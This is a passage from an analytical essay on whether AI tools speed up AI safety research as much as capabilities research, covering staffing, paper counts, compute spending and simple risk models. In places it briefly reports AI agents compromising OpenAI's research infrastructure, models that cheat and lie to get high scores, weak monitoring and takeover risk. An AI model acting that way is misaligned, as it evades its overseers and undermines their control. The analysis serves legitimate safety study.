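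This is an illustrative assumption, not an estimate. If it were roughly right, compute would matter for safety research too, though with strongly diminishing returns.

The advantage of experiments that need little compute can quickly disappear when researchers have to run many of them. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, by interpretability researcher Dan Braun, describes his team's work on splitting a neural network's parameters into simpler parts. The team trained toy models, which are tiny networks built for experiments, with many different settings. They studied the results, then tried more settings or changed the training objective. This cycle took up most of their time because there were more than 20 possible objectives and other details to vary.

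Braun used to think that speeding up safety research tenfold would require AI systems so capable that they would be very dangerous. He changed his mind when he saw how much of his team's time went into routine steps. He estimated that even if AI models stopped improving, 6 to 12 months of work on the software around them could make his research 3 to 5 times as fast as it had been a year earlier. Many agents would each run a few rounds of experiments, and people would review the best results and choose what to try next. He thought a tenfold speedup would require only somewhat better models.

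Two months later, Braun lowered the estimate for his current work to between 1.5 and 2. His team had moved from toy models to real ones. Training runs that had taken less than an hour now took more than three, so the researchers had to choose experiments more carefully. The results were also harder to interpret. Braun still believed that better software could have made the earlier work 3 to 5 times as fast. He also still believed that he used to underestimate the gains for safety research, though by less than he had thought.

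Both changes reduce the gain, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a round of experiments on a toy model takes one hour of training and four hours of a person's time. If agents cut the person's time to half an hour, the round takes 1.5 hours instead of five, which is 3.3 times as fast. With a real model, training might take four hours. If the results are also so unclear that agents save only half of the person's four hours, the round takes six hours instead of eight, which is 1.3 times as fast.

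Braun's revision shows that an estimate based on safety experiments that need little compute may not hold once researchers test their ideas on realistic models. It doesn't show that safety research gains less than capabilities research, because long training runs would slow capabilities researchers in the same way, and much of their work already involves real models. Both of his estimates concern a single research project, and he made them before he could measure the gain.

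A commenter on Braun's post agreed that researchers waste a lot of time on routine work but doubted that it was easy to automate. The commenter had already made their experiments quick to run, and expected to gain more by improving that setup than by handing work to agents. Agents save less time for researchers whose setup is already efficient, whatever kind of research they do.

### A worked comparison

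The formulas that Kwa used for Anthropic show how these arguments could add up. If AI increases the amount of code researchers produce and doesn't help with anything else, then

progress multiplier = (increase in code)^(coding share × labour exponent).

As in Kwa's calculation, the coding share is the fraction of their time researchers spent coding before they had AI. The labour exponent is 1 for research that needs no compute, and it falls as research depends more on compute.

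The example starts with Anthropic's eightfold increase in code. For capabilities research, it uses Kwa's coding share of 0.5 and Greenblatt's labour exponent of 0.55. For safety research, it assumes a labour exponent of 0.8 because many safety experiments need less compute. Nobody has measured the 0.8, and the figures for capabilities research are rough guesses too.

| Kind of research | Increase in code | Coding share | Labour exponent | Progress multiplier |
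|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 8 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.77 |
| Safety, same coding share | 8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.30 |
| Safety, less coding | 8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.65 |
| Safety, smaller increase in code | 4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.74 |

With the same coding share, safety research gains more because compute holds it back less. With these exponents, the two fields gain equally when safety researchers spend about 34% of their time coding, so at 30% they would gain less than capabilities researchers. Safety research would also gain less if agents increased its output of useful code by a smaller factor, for example because its results are harder to check. Even with a fourfold increase, it would gain slightly less than capabilities research.

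The areas that need the least compute may also involve the least coding. Suppose an alignment theorist spends 5% of her time coding and needs no compute for experiments, so that her labour exponent is 1. Eight times as much code would speed up her research by only 11% (8^0.05 ≈ 1.11). Tests for dangerous capabilities involve a lot of engineering but don't usually require training a large model, so they might gain far more. Wehner's scores fit this pattern, with these tests highest among the safety areas and alignment theory lowest.

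All these figures assume that AI helps only with code. If it also made researchers twice as productive at everything else, such as framing questions and interpreting results, the multiplier would rise to 2.14 for capabilities research and 2.43 for safety research with a coding share of 0.3. Safety would again gain more, because researchers who code least have the most other work to speed up. Africa's guess of a twofold gain on turning worries into precise questions would therefore be good news for safety research, provided that AI helped as much with the rest of the thinking.

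Which side gains more depends on how much of their time researchers on each side spend coding, how much useful code AI adds, how much it helps with other work, and how much limited compute slows them down. Small changes in any of these can reverse the order. The multipliers measure each side's pace relative to its own earlier pace, so they don't show which side is making more progress overall.

### Measuring the difference

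Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI is automating AI research and what effects that has. Three could directly compare how much AI helps safety and capabilities researchers.

| Metric | What it would compare | Feasibility, according to Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of AI on research tasks | How fast AI improves at safety tasks and at capabilities tasks | High |
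| Trials with people and AI | People alone, AI alone, and people working with AI, on both kinds of task | Moderate |
| Staff surveys | Self-reported gains by team, such as safety and pretraining | High |

To compare the two fields fairly, evaluations would need to give agents the same model, time and compute, and tasks that experts in each field found similarly difficult. Chan and colleagues point out that most existing tests cover software engineering and that researchers still need to develop more for safety work, such as interpretability and red teaming. Even then, the comparison could overstate how much AI helps safety research, because tests with an automatic score would leave out the safety problems that are hardest to check, where AI probably helps least.

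Trials could include some of those problems, because experts could grade the results by hand. They would also measure what researchers gain from working with AI, which tests of agents alone don't. But a company would have to recruit skilled capabilities and safety researchers and have some of them work without AI, which METR has found increasingly difficult. The results would also depend on how experienced the participants were and which tasks the organisers chose.

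Surveys are the cheapest option. Chan and colleagues suggest asking how much AI speeds up each kind of task and how many hours a week it saves. If safety teams gained less, the answers for each task would show whether they do less coding or get less help with the same work. People misjudge their own gains, but the ratio between safety and pretraining researchers' gains would still be right if both groups overestimated by the same proportion. The ratio would be misleading if safety researchers were more sceptical about AI, as METR's staff may have been.

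Another of the 14 metrics would help fill in the worked comparison. Chan and colleagues suggest software that records how researchers divide their time between activities such as coding, designing experiments and reviewing AI output. Records broken down by team would show how much time safety and capabilities researchers now spend coding. The formula instead needs the share of time they spent coding before AI, which companies might be able to estimate from older records. The software would have to protect employees' privacy, and it couldn't record someone thinking about a problem on a walk.

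No company appears to have published a study that uses any of these methods to compare safety and capabilities research. Existing tests of agents mostly cover one kind of research or combine the two, and they don't use matched tasks. Chen and colleagues' comparison with human researchers comes closest to a trial, but it covered only safety problems and strictly limited participants' use of AI.

Company surveys have come closest to comparing the two kinds of research. Early in 2026, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic based its judgement about automated research mainly on a survey of 16 staff, too few to compare teams. METR (2026) has since urged AI companies to run larger and more careful surveys. By METR's October assessment, Anthropic had figures by team, but none for safety researchers are public. OpenAI publishes agent use by department,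 and median use in research rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026, but it counts all research as one department.

Outside reviewers may be able to get the missing figures. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR confidential information about how they used AI internally and how fast their research was progressing for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A reviewer with similar access could ask each company for the gains its safety and pretraining teams reported and publish only the ratio, which would reveal little about how the company trains its models.

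## How many people and how much money each side has

If AI tools sped up both kinds of research by the same factor, capabilities research would still gain more in absolute terms, because it has more people and far more money. How much more is hard to say, because estimates of safety's share of published AI research range from 0.04% to 12%, depending on what counts as safety and which papers count as AI research.

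### Counting safety researchers

The most detailed public headcount of AI safety organisations dates from September 2025. It estimates that organisations doing technical research had 620 full-time equivalents, and those working on policy, governance and advocacy had 489. Estimates by the same author for 2022 were about 300 and 100.

The compiler found the organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated their staff numbers from their websites. For broader institutes, he guessed what fraction of the staff worked on safety. People who know the organisations have corrected some of the figures. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, listed with 10 people, put the number at about 18. Someone at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought only about a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on relevant topics. One training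 organisation, Apart Research, appears in the technical list twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

The numbers for the AI companies look low. The technical list has 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. The compiler counted only full-time safety teams and said he might be underestimating them. In March 2026, Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, made another rough estimate, that the people focused on safety might still fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred at most.

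The list also leaves out most people who do safety research without belonging to a safety organisation. A separate project used a language model to find safety papers at three leading machine-learning conferences, then looked for links to known safety organisations and funders. It found such links in about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers, or about a quarter. If the 620 people on the list were the same share of everyone doing technical safety research, the total would be around 2,400. This estimate is rough because many people who write safety papers spend most of their time on other things, and because safety organisations publish much of their work on blogs, which the project didn't count.

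Chinese researchers are probably the largest group missing from the technical list, which includes only one group at a Chinese university. ETO, a research-data project at Georgetown University, counted 6,772 English-language safety articles with Chinese-affiliated authors published from 2019 to 2024, second only to the United States with 11,829. Tsinghua University contributed to 588.

No comparable headcount for 2026 seems to exist, but the number has probably risen a lot. One estimate is that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships this year, several times as many as the list had in technical jobs. It is uncertain how many will stay in the field. MATS, one of the most selective programmes, reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, compared with 37% for an introductory course. If 37% of 2,000 fellows stayed, that would be 740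 people, enough to more than double the technical list. However, some people complete more than one fellowship, and organisations are short of experienced researchers to supervise newcomers.

### Counting capabilities researchers

Nobody appears to have published a matching count of capabilities researchers. Companies' total staff numbers are easier to find but include many other employees. Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors* reports that OpenAI planned to grow from roughly 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of 2026. Many of the new jobs are in sales. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that research made up only 7% of OpenAI's open roles in March and 12% of Anthropic's, while sales and related work made up 28% of OpenAI's and 31% of Anthropic's.

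Vacancies don't show what existing staff do, so these percentages can't be applied to the whole company. Suppose a fifth of OpenAI's 4,500 employees did research. That would be 900 people, more than everyone on the technical safety list. If 15 of them worked on safety, OpenAI would have 59 other researchers for each safety researcher, but if 100 did, it would have eight. The ratio depends so heavily on the number of safety researchers that a headcount with errors this large can't establish it.

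For the wider field, published papers are a better guide than headcounts, because researchers can at least count both sides in the same way.

### Safety's share of published papers

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) classified 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. The narrow definition of safety covered aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. The model put doubtful cases in the safety or ethics class, and a second, more detailed pass removed papers in which safety was only a side issue. Of the 3,172 papers that first looked like safety research, 2,182 remained.

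By this count, safety grew from 34 papers (0.5% of the total) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. The share rose fastest between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.0%.

Silva checked the labels by running a sample through a model from a different company. The two models gave the same answer for 98% of papers on whether to keep them after the first pass, and for 85% on whether safety or ethics was a central concern. Most papers passed the second test, so the models would often have agreed on it by chance. When they disagreed on it, a human reviewer sided with Silva's model in 29 of 34 cases. Errors like these are much too small to explain the growth, but they make the exact share less certain.

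The separate project on three conferences found a similar share for 2025 (6.1%). It found 8.3% for 2026, based on the two conferences that had taken place. Its categories were similar to Silva's and its model was from the same family, so its results don't independently confirm Silva's.

Broader definitions of safety research give different estimates. *Brainrot* (2026) found that about 12% of papers at top AI conferences in 2025 concerned safety, up from about 9% in 2022. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* used a very broad definition and covered all English-language AI research, not just leading conferences. ETO staff trained a classifier on articles they had labelled by hand, and it identified about 45,000 safety articles published between 2018 and 2023, or 2% of the total.

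ETO's newer data suggest that safety's share of AI articles is slightly higher, at nearly 3%. If 11,829 articles are 21% of the world's safety articles, there were about 56,000 between 2019 and 2024. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about two million AI articles.

| What counts as safety | What it is a share of | Safety's share | Other papers per safety paper |
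|---|---|---|---|
| AI control, scheming, tests for dangerous capabilities and biological risk (Silva) | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | 0.04% | about 2,500 |
| Safety of highly capable systems (Silva) | Ten conferences, 2025 | 6.4% | 15 |
| Broad definition (*Brainrot*) | Top AI conferences, 2025 | 12% | 7 |
| Very broad definition (ETO) | All English-language AI research, 2018–2023 | 2% | 49 |
| Very broad definition (calculated from ETO's figures) | All English-language AI research, 2019–2024 | nearly 3% | about 35 |

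ETO's definition is among the broadest but gives one of the lowest shares, because most of the two million articles apply AI to fields such as medicine and never appear at the leading conferences. The conference figures are more useful for a comparison with capabilities research, since applied work such as training a model to read X-rays doesn't make frontier systems more capable.

The effect of the definition is clearest when different people classify the same papers. Silva compared his model's first-pass labels with those of Roytburg and Miller, who also counted work on robustness and verification as safety. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller labelled as safety, Silva's model gave only 27% the same label. Across all the papers that both labelled, Roytburg and Miller's definition gives nearly three times as many safety papers as Silva's.

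The narrowest row in the table includes only 28 papers. Its topics matter a great deal to people who worry about AI systems escaping human control, but researchers often publish this work as company reports, preprints or blog posts, which Silva didn't include. For example, companies regularly report tests for dangerous capabilities in the documents they publish with new models. The 0.04% fairly describes what conferences accept, but it greatly understates how much of this research exists.

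### What companies choose to publish

Safety looks like a larger part of companies' research when judged by their publications. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, dividing the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. Safety and reliability made up 255 of 1,272 corporate papers (20%), compared with 438 of 3,140 academic papers (14%).

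Companies may put less than a fifth of their research effort into safety, because they may publish a larger share of their safety work than of their other work. Suppose a company finishes 100 projects, 10 of them on safety. If it publishes eight of the safety projects and 12 of the others, safety will make up 40% of its published research but only 10% of all its research. Companies have good commercial reasons to publish this way, since they want to keep better training methods secret, while publishing a safety method can improve their reputation.

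Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* compared individual companies by using a language model to classify the titles of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers by Google DeepMind. It found that safety's share was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. But commenters pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate site that Finke hadn't included, and that DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to language models, which makes its safety share look smaller. One argued that no public data could answer the question, because the leading companies rarely publish research that improves their best models. That seems right. Papers can show how published safety research is growing, but measuring safety's share of the research inside a company requires the company's own records.

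### Money

The available figures for money are even harder to compare, because some cover safety research while others cover whole companies.

| Spending | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic funding for AI safety, 2024 | $110–130 million | Estimate |
| OpenAI's compute, 2026 | $50 billion | Testimony by the company's president |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 | nearly $10 billion | Published by Epoch AI |
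| Companies' spending on safety research | unknown | Not disclosed |

The philanthropic estimate is the least reliable number in the table because it comes from Longterm Wiki, a reference site written largely by AI. The OpenAI figure comes from Epoch AI, which reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend three times as much on compute as in 2025. The Anthropic figure comes from Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

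At $50 billion a year, OpenAI would spend about $137 million a day on compute, slightly more than philanthropists gave to AI safety in all of 2024. Much of that compute serves customers, and some goes to safety research. But even if only a tenth went to capabilities research, OpenAI alone would spend about 40 times as much on compute for that research as philanthropists gave to AI safety that year.

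Philanthropy is only one source of money for safety, and perhaps not the largest. Governments also fund safety institutes, though nobody seems to have added up their budgets. The British government set aside an initial £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute. In the 2025 headcount, the British institute has 75 people, the European AI Office has 50 and the American equivalent has 10, including policy staff.

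AI companies don't publish their own safety budgets, which may be larger than either. Olson says spending on safety roles looks like "a rounding error" beside spending on more powerful models. That could well be true of pay for safety staff, because pay of any kind is now a minor cost. In February 2026, Luke Emberson and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI estimated that research and inference compute made up 54% to 62% of costs across three AI companies, while staff made up less than a quarter. A company could therefore double its safety team without much effect on its total spending, though the team's compute could cost far more than its salaries.

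### How fast each side is growing

| Measure | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at technical safety organisations | 2010–2025 | 21% |
| Safety articles, very broad definition (ETO) | 2018–2023 | 33% |
| Safety papers at ten conferences (Silva) | 2020–2025 | 107% |
| All other papers at the same conferences (Silva) | 2020–2025 | 22% |
| OpenAI's compute spending (Epoch AI) | Recent trend | 200% |
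| Anthropic's compute spending (Epoch AI) | Recent trend | 300% |

The number of safety papers at the leading conferences has roughly doubled every year, while the number of other papers has grown by about a fifth. But the absolute gap is still widening. In 2025 the conferences accepted about 700 more safety papers than in 2024, and about 4,900 more other papers.

The number of staff at safety organisations grew much more slowly than the number of safety papers, which suggests that most new papers come from outside those organisations. In the project on three conferences, five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of 954 did. Some of the newcomers are probably working on problems that companies now need to solve for commercial reasons, such as stopping chatbots from producing harmful text. Others may have started calling similar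 work safety research once the term became popular. Effort on the problems that safety organisations care about most has therefore probably grown less than the number of papers.

Safety staffing at OpenAI may be roughly keeping pace with the company's overall headcount. The time employees spent on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September 2026, and the company's plan to reach 8,000 employees would increase its total staff by 78%. Both increases are far smaller than the growth in compute. They may match only by coincidence, because the first is a disclosed measurement and the second is a plan that covers salespeople as well as researchers.

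### A pledge of compute

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to its Superalignment team, which did safety research. In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never given the team that much and had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

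Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the compute it set aside would have fallen from 20% to about 2% of its total within two years. The promise covered only a share of the compute the company had in 2023, and Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's compute tripled each year between 2023 and 2025. If OpenAI had instead promised a fixed share of each year's compute, the amount would have grown with the company.

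None of the leading companies appears to publish the share of compute that safety research now receives.

### Why compute is replacing headcount

Counting people worked reasonably well while people did nearly all the research. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's researchers were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human one, and the number was rising fast. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can run many copies of an automated researcher in parallel, around the clock, for as long as it has the compute. Once agents do useful research, a team's effective labour therefore depends on its compute as well as its staff:

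effective labour = human workdays + (agent-workdays × value of an agent-workday relative to a human one).

The table shows the ratio of effective capabilities labour to effective safety labour at a hypothetical company with 900 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers, assuming that an agent-workday is worth a fifth of a human one. Each column gives the safety side a different share of the company's agents.

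| Agent-workdays per human workday | Safety gets 2% of agents | Safety gets 10% | Safety gets 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 3.1 | 13.4 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| 30 | 30.8 | 9.0 | 2.7 |

With no agents, the capabilities side has nine times as much labour as the safety side because it has nine times as many people. With 30 agent-workdays for each human workday, it could have about three to 31 times as much, depending on how compute is divided, even if nobody is hired or moved. At that point, the manager who divides the compute has more influence over the balance between the two sides than the manager who does the hiring.

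The formula treats agents as replacements for people, but people still have to frame open-ended questions and check the agents' work. If safety research needs more of this human judgement, giving a small safety team a large share of the agents will help less than the table suggests, because headcount limits how much agent work the team can direct and review. Chan and colleagues note that companies may even hire more researchers as automation advances, as long as people remain the bottleneck. A large shift of work from people to agents might therefore not show up in headcount.

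Safety researchers outside the big companies have to buy their compute. In October, the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents would have cost a customer about $2,400 a day. If all 620 people on the technical safety list used agents that much for 250 working days a year, it would cost about $370 million, roughly three times the philanthropic funding for 2024. At the level of use OpenAI reported in August, the cost would be about $93 million. Some people on the list work at AI companies and don't pay these prices, but independent organisations could fall behind quickly even if their staff numbers kept growing.

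Money goes further in research that needs only small models. Anthropic's April experiment on weak-to-strong supervision cost about $18,000. A donor with $10 million could pay for more than 500 experiments of that size. It would be much harder to find 500 problems as well defined as that one, or enough people to judge the results.

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies track the number of researchers on each team, how compute is divided between activities, and compute's share of research spending. Companies probably have most of this data already, since they budget for staff and chips. But the proposed compute categories are activities such as pretraining, evaluation, experiments and running agents internally. Safety and capabilities teams could both do any of the last three, so the records would show safety's share of compute only if companies also noted which team used it and for what.

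Companies treat detailed compute figures as highly sensitive. They might be more willing to publish just the percentage of compute they spend on safety, but they could easily inflate it, for instance by counting all training on human feedback as safety research. An outside reviewer would need to see which projects a company had included before comparing its percentage with another company's.

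## What unequal speed-ups would mean for risk

Faster research can change how soon a dangerous AI system could arrive and how much safety research people will have finished by then. If AI tools speed up capabilities and safety research equally, only the timing changes. People disagree about whether earlier arrival alone would matter.

### A simple model

Let one unit of capability be a year's progress at the pace before AI tools. Suppose each unit creates problems that take one unit of safety research to solve, but safety researchers finish only 0.8 units a year. If AI tools then speed up both sides,

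safety research per unit of capability = 0.8 × safety's progress multiplier ÷ capabilities' progress multiplier.

The 0.8 is made up, because nobody has a common unit for the two kinds of research. The table also assumes that a serious danger appears after 10 units of capability.

| Progress multipliers | Safety research per unit of capability | Years until the danger | Units of safety research finished by then |
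|---|---|---|---|
| No AI tools | 0.8 | 10 | 8 |
| Capabilities 2, safety 2 | 0.8 | 5 | 8 |
| Capabilities 2, safety 1.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 6 |
| Capabilities 1.5, safety 2 | 1.07 | 6.7 | 10.7 |

Without AI tools, safety research is 2 units short when the danger appears. If capabilities and safety research both double their pace, the shortfall is still 2 units, but the danger arrives in half the time. If capabilities research doubles its pace but safety research becomes only 1.5 times as fast, the shortfall doubles to 4 units. A company that stopped capabilities work when the danger appeared would then need 3.3 years to catch up on safety (4 units ÷ 1.2 units per year), compared with 1.25 years if both had doubled.

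Equal multipliers also widen the absolute gap between capabilities and safety labour, but they don't change the ratio. If a company has 900 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers, and AI doubles everyone's effective labour, it has the equivalent of 1,800 and 200. The gap grows from 800 to 1,600, while the ratio stays at nine to one. When AI reaches any given level of capability, the safety side will therefore have done as much work as it would have without the speed-up. The wider gap doesn't add to the risk unless reaching that level sooner does.

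Spillover makes the two sides less independent. Suppose a tenth of direct capabilities progress also counts as safety progress, and a fifth of direct safety progress also counts as capabilities progress. If researchers do *r* units of direct safety work for each unit of direct capabilities work, then

overall ratio = (*r* + 0.1) ÷ (1 + 0.2*r*).

Spillover softens the effect of an unequal speed-up, so the overall ratio falls only from 0.78 to 0.63 when *r* falls from 0.8 to 0.6. Spillover also means that faster safety research makes the danger arrive sooner. Doubling the pace of safety research alone would raise the overall ratio to 1.29, but capabilities would also advance 14% faster.

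A project with effects on both sides raises the ratio if

safety progress it adds ÷ capabilities progress it adds > the ratio so far.

If the ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress is 0.8, a project that adds one unit to each improves the ratio, even though it leaves less time. Whether reinforcement learning from human feedback improved this ratio depends on how much of the investment that followed ChatGPT one attributes to it.

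### When both sides speed up equally

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, used to think that speeding up capabilities and safety research by the same proportion matters little for alignment. This view is appealing because, in the model, if both kinds of research double in pace, researchers meet the same problems in the same order and have done just as much work on each by the time it becomes urgent.

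Other people object even to building harmless systems sooner. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* describes the argument that chatbots which hurt nobody still "burn timeline", because every advance brings forward the point at which AI may become dangerous. Reaching that point earlier would do no harm if everything that protects people sped up as well.

Much of society's response to AI doesn't speed up when AI research does. Anthropic points out that more intelligence can't bring forward an election whose date a constitution sets, or reveal what a drug does over decades of use. If a law takes three years to go from first draft to enforcement and AI progress doubles in speed, AI will advance in that time as much as it would have in six years at the old pace. The law may then cover systems that nobody uses any more.

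Safety research also includes slow human work, such as reviewing evidence and deciding whether it is good enough. If this makes up 40% of the work and AI can't speed it up, then by Amdahl's law safety research can never become more than 2.5 times as fast. If safety research reached that limit and capabilities research became 5 times as fast, the ratio in the model would fall from 0.8 to 0.4. Human review slows capabilities research too, but automatic checks can replace more of it in that field. Equal speed-ups may therefore be possible while they are small and become impossible later.

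One answer is to use AI to help institutions keep up. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* argues that human intellectual abilities will not speed up much compared with AI. It recommends that governments use grants, prizes and purchase guarantees to get companies to build AI for forecasting, policy analysis and finding agreements that benefit both sides. Such tools could help officials draft a law in weeks instead of months. They would save less time on holding a public consultation, winning a vote or hiring inspectors.

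In lectures from November 2026, published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano himself argues that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and that developers should probably slow down now. If people built AI as fast and easily as they could, he thinks the chance of a takeover would be roughly 50%. He hopes the real chance is much lower, and he stresses that any such number is a subjective opinion because no quantitative model or comparable past event exists.

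This is consistent with Christiano's older view, which was about everything speeding up together. He now expects AI to start automating AI research within a year or two, as it has already started to do in mathematics, and he doesn't think anyone can yet count on the available fixes for models that cheat and lie to get high scores. If he is right on both points, safety research isn't keeping up.

### How much safety research each stage requires

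The simple model assumes that every unit of capability requires the same amount of safety research. Owen Cotton-Barratt thinks the amount developers have to invest to stay safe, which he calls the safety tax, rises and then falls as they build more powerful systems.

For existential risk, Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to be low when systems are about as capable as people. Such a system would struggle to gain power of its own or run a leading AI laboratory in secret. It might try to steer a company's research from the inside, but the company could watch for this and stop it.

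He expects the tax to be highest for systems that are mildly to moderately superintelligent, meaning somewhat more capable than people at most things. He expects it to be lower for much stronger systems, because by then researchers and their AI systems will probably have worked out general methods for supervising systems smarter than themselves.

Cotton-Barratt also thinks automation is most likely to be uneven in the middle period. Before it, AI's ability to automate research advances at a human pace, so no field can get very far ahead. After it, AI can probably automate everything, and the balance between fields depends on how people divide the compute. In between, AI might do one kind of research far better than any person while being little help with another. He thinks capabilities research is more likely to get ahead than safety research, because it has better metrics and requires less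 philosophical judgement, though the reverse is possible in principle.

The next table uses made-up numbers to show how a peak in the safety research required changes the simple model. Each of the three stages covers 5 units of capability. The stages require 2, 6 and 3 units of safety research, which the table adds up.

| Stage reached | Safety research required so far | Finished at a ratio of 0.8 | Finished at a ratio of 0.6 |
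|---|---|---|---|
| About as capable as people | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Mild to moderate superintelligence | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Strong superintelligence | 11 | 12 | 9 |

At a ratio of 0.8, safety research just meets the peak, because researchers did more than they needed to at the start. At 0.6, it falls 2 units short. Both ratios leave a surplus after the first stage, so a company could do adequate safety work for years and still be unprepared for the next stage.

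The example also assumes that early work stays useful. If methods for weaker models don't carry over to stronger ones, researchers enter the middle stage with no surplus and finish only 4 of the 6 units they need, even at a ratio of 0.8. The evidence on whether methods carry over is mixed. One of the methods that Anthropic's agents found for training a strong model with a weak one hardly helped on Claude Sonnet 4, but the agents' later methods for reducing bad behaviour worked on somewhat larger models.

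Cotton-Barratt says he isn't very confident in this account, and parts of it look weaker now. He expected AI systems to have difficulty operating inside a leading company against its wishes, provided the company was watching for this. OpenAI kept control when agents compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026, but the incident suggests that the tax is already higher than he expected for systems at this stage.

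The later fall in the tax is uncertain too. It depends on AI systems becoming good at questions without clear right answers, such as what a wiser version of their users would want. A reader of Cotton-Barratt's essay gave only a 30% or 40% chance that superintelligent systems would be good at such questions unless their developers made a special effort. Cotton-Barratt replied that AI would at least become good at complex questions that have true answers nobody can test directly, and that alignment is one of these.

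### Which field AI speeds up first

Wehner scored ten research areas by how easily AI could speed them up, and described two possible futures to explain why the order matters.

In one possible future, AI makes capabilities research ten times as fast in 2030, so a single year brings as much progress as the decade from 2015 to 2025. Alignment research doesn't speed up much until 2032 because it needs new concepts and has few clear signs of success. In the other, AI contributes to many fields in 2030, and safety researchers solve key problems that year. Capabilities research continues at its old pace because it depends mostly on more compute. By the time AI can speed up capabilities research in 2032, the most important safety problems are already solved.

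The simple model gives an idea of what two years would be worth.

| From 2030 to 2032 | Units of capability | Units of safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research speeds up tenfold | 20 | 1.6 |
| Safety research speeds up tenfold | 2 | 16 |

In the first case, safety research is 18.4 units behind by 2032. Speeding it up tenfold then wouldn't close the gap, because it would produce 8 units a year while capabilities advanced by 10. Even if capabilities research stopped, safety research would need 2.3 years at that faster rate to catch up. Automating capabilities research first can therefore leave safety research behind even after safety research is automated too.

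A capabilities lead at today's multipliers would do much less damage. If capabilities research were twice as fast for two years and safety research didn't speed up, AI would advance by 4 units while safety researchers finished 1.6 units of work. The shortfall would grow by 2.4 units, compared with 0.4 if neither had sped up. There is probably still time to correct an unequal speed-up, but each further doubling of the capabilities multiplier leaves less time.

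The second future may be too optimistic. It assumes that researchers can solve the problems of much more capable systems before anyone has built one to study, and that the solutions don't make AI more capable. Wehner's scores are higher for most capabilities areas than for any safety area, which points towards the first future. He adds that one advance in AI might speed up every area at nearly the same time, in which case the order would matter less.

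### Where the balance stands

Nobody has measured the real ratio, so the best available evidence is what companies and their reviewers have concluded about present risk.

OpenAI warns that it can't assume safety will keep pace. It also says that more capable systems can become harder to monitor, and that it doesn't yet know how to safely reach AI that fully automates its own development.

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of serious harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

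METR reviewed that part of the report in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk had been low in July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

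The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wide access to data and staff that METR had for its November assessment of research speed. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

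When capabilities are advancing quickly, it matters why a company's models are low-risk. Safeguards that work now may also keep a somewhat stronger model safe, but the argument that models couldn't do much harm even if they tried gets weaker with each new model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and lists as a limitation that the relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

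If Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as before, as METR estimates, this kind of reassurance will run out in about half the time. Anthropic seems to expect the pace to continue. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for a dramatic acceleration due to AI. This suggests that safety research wasn't yet the main thing keeping the risk low in mid-2026, though it doesn't show that safety research is progressing slowly.

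### Early access and reserved compute

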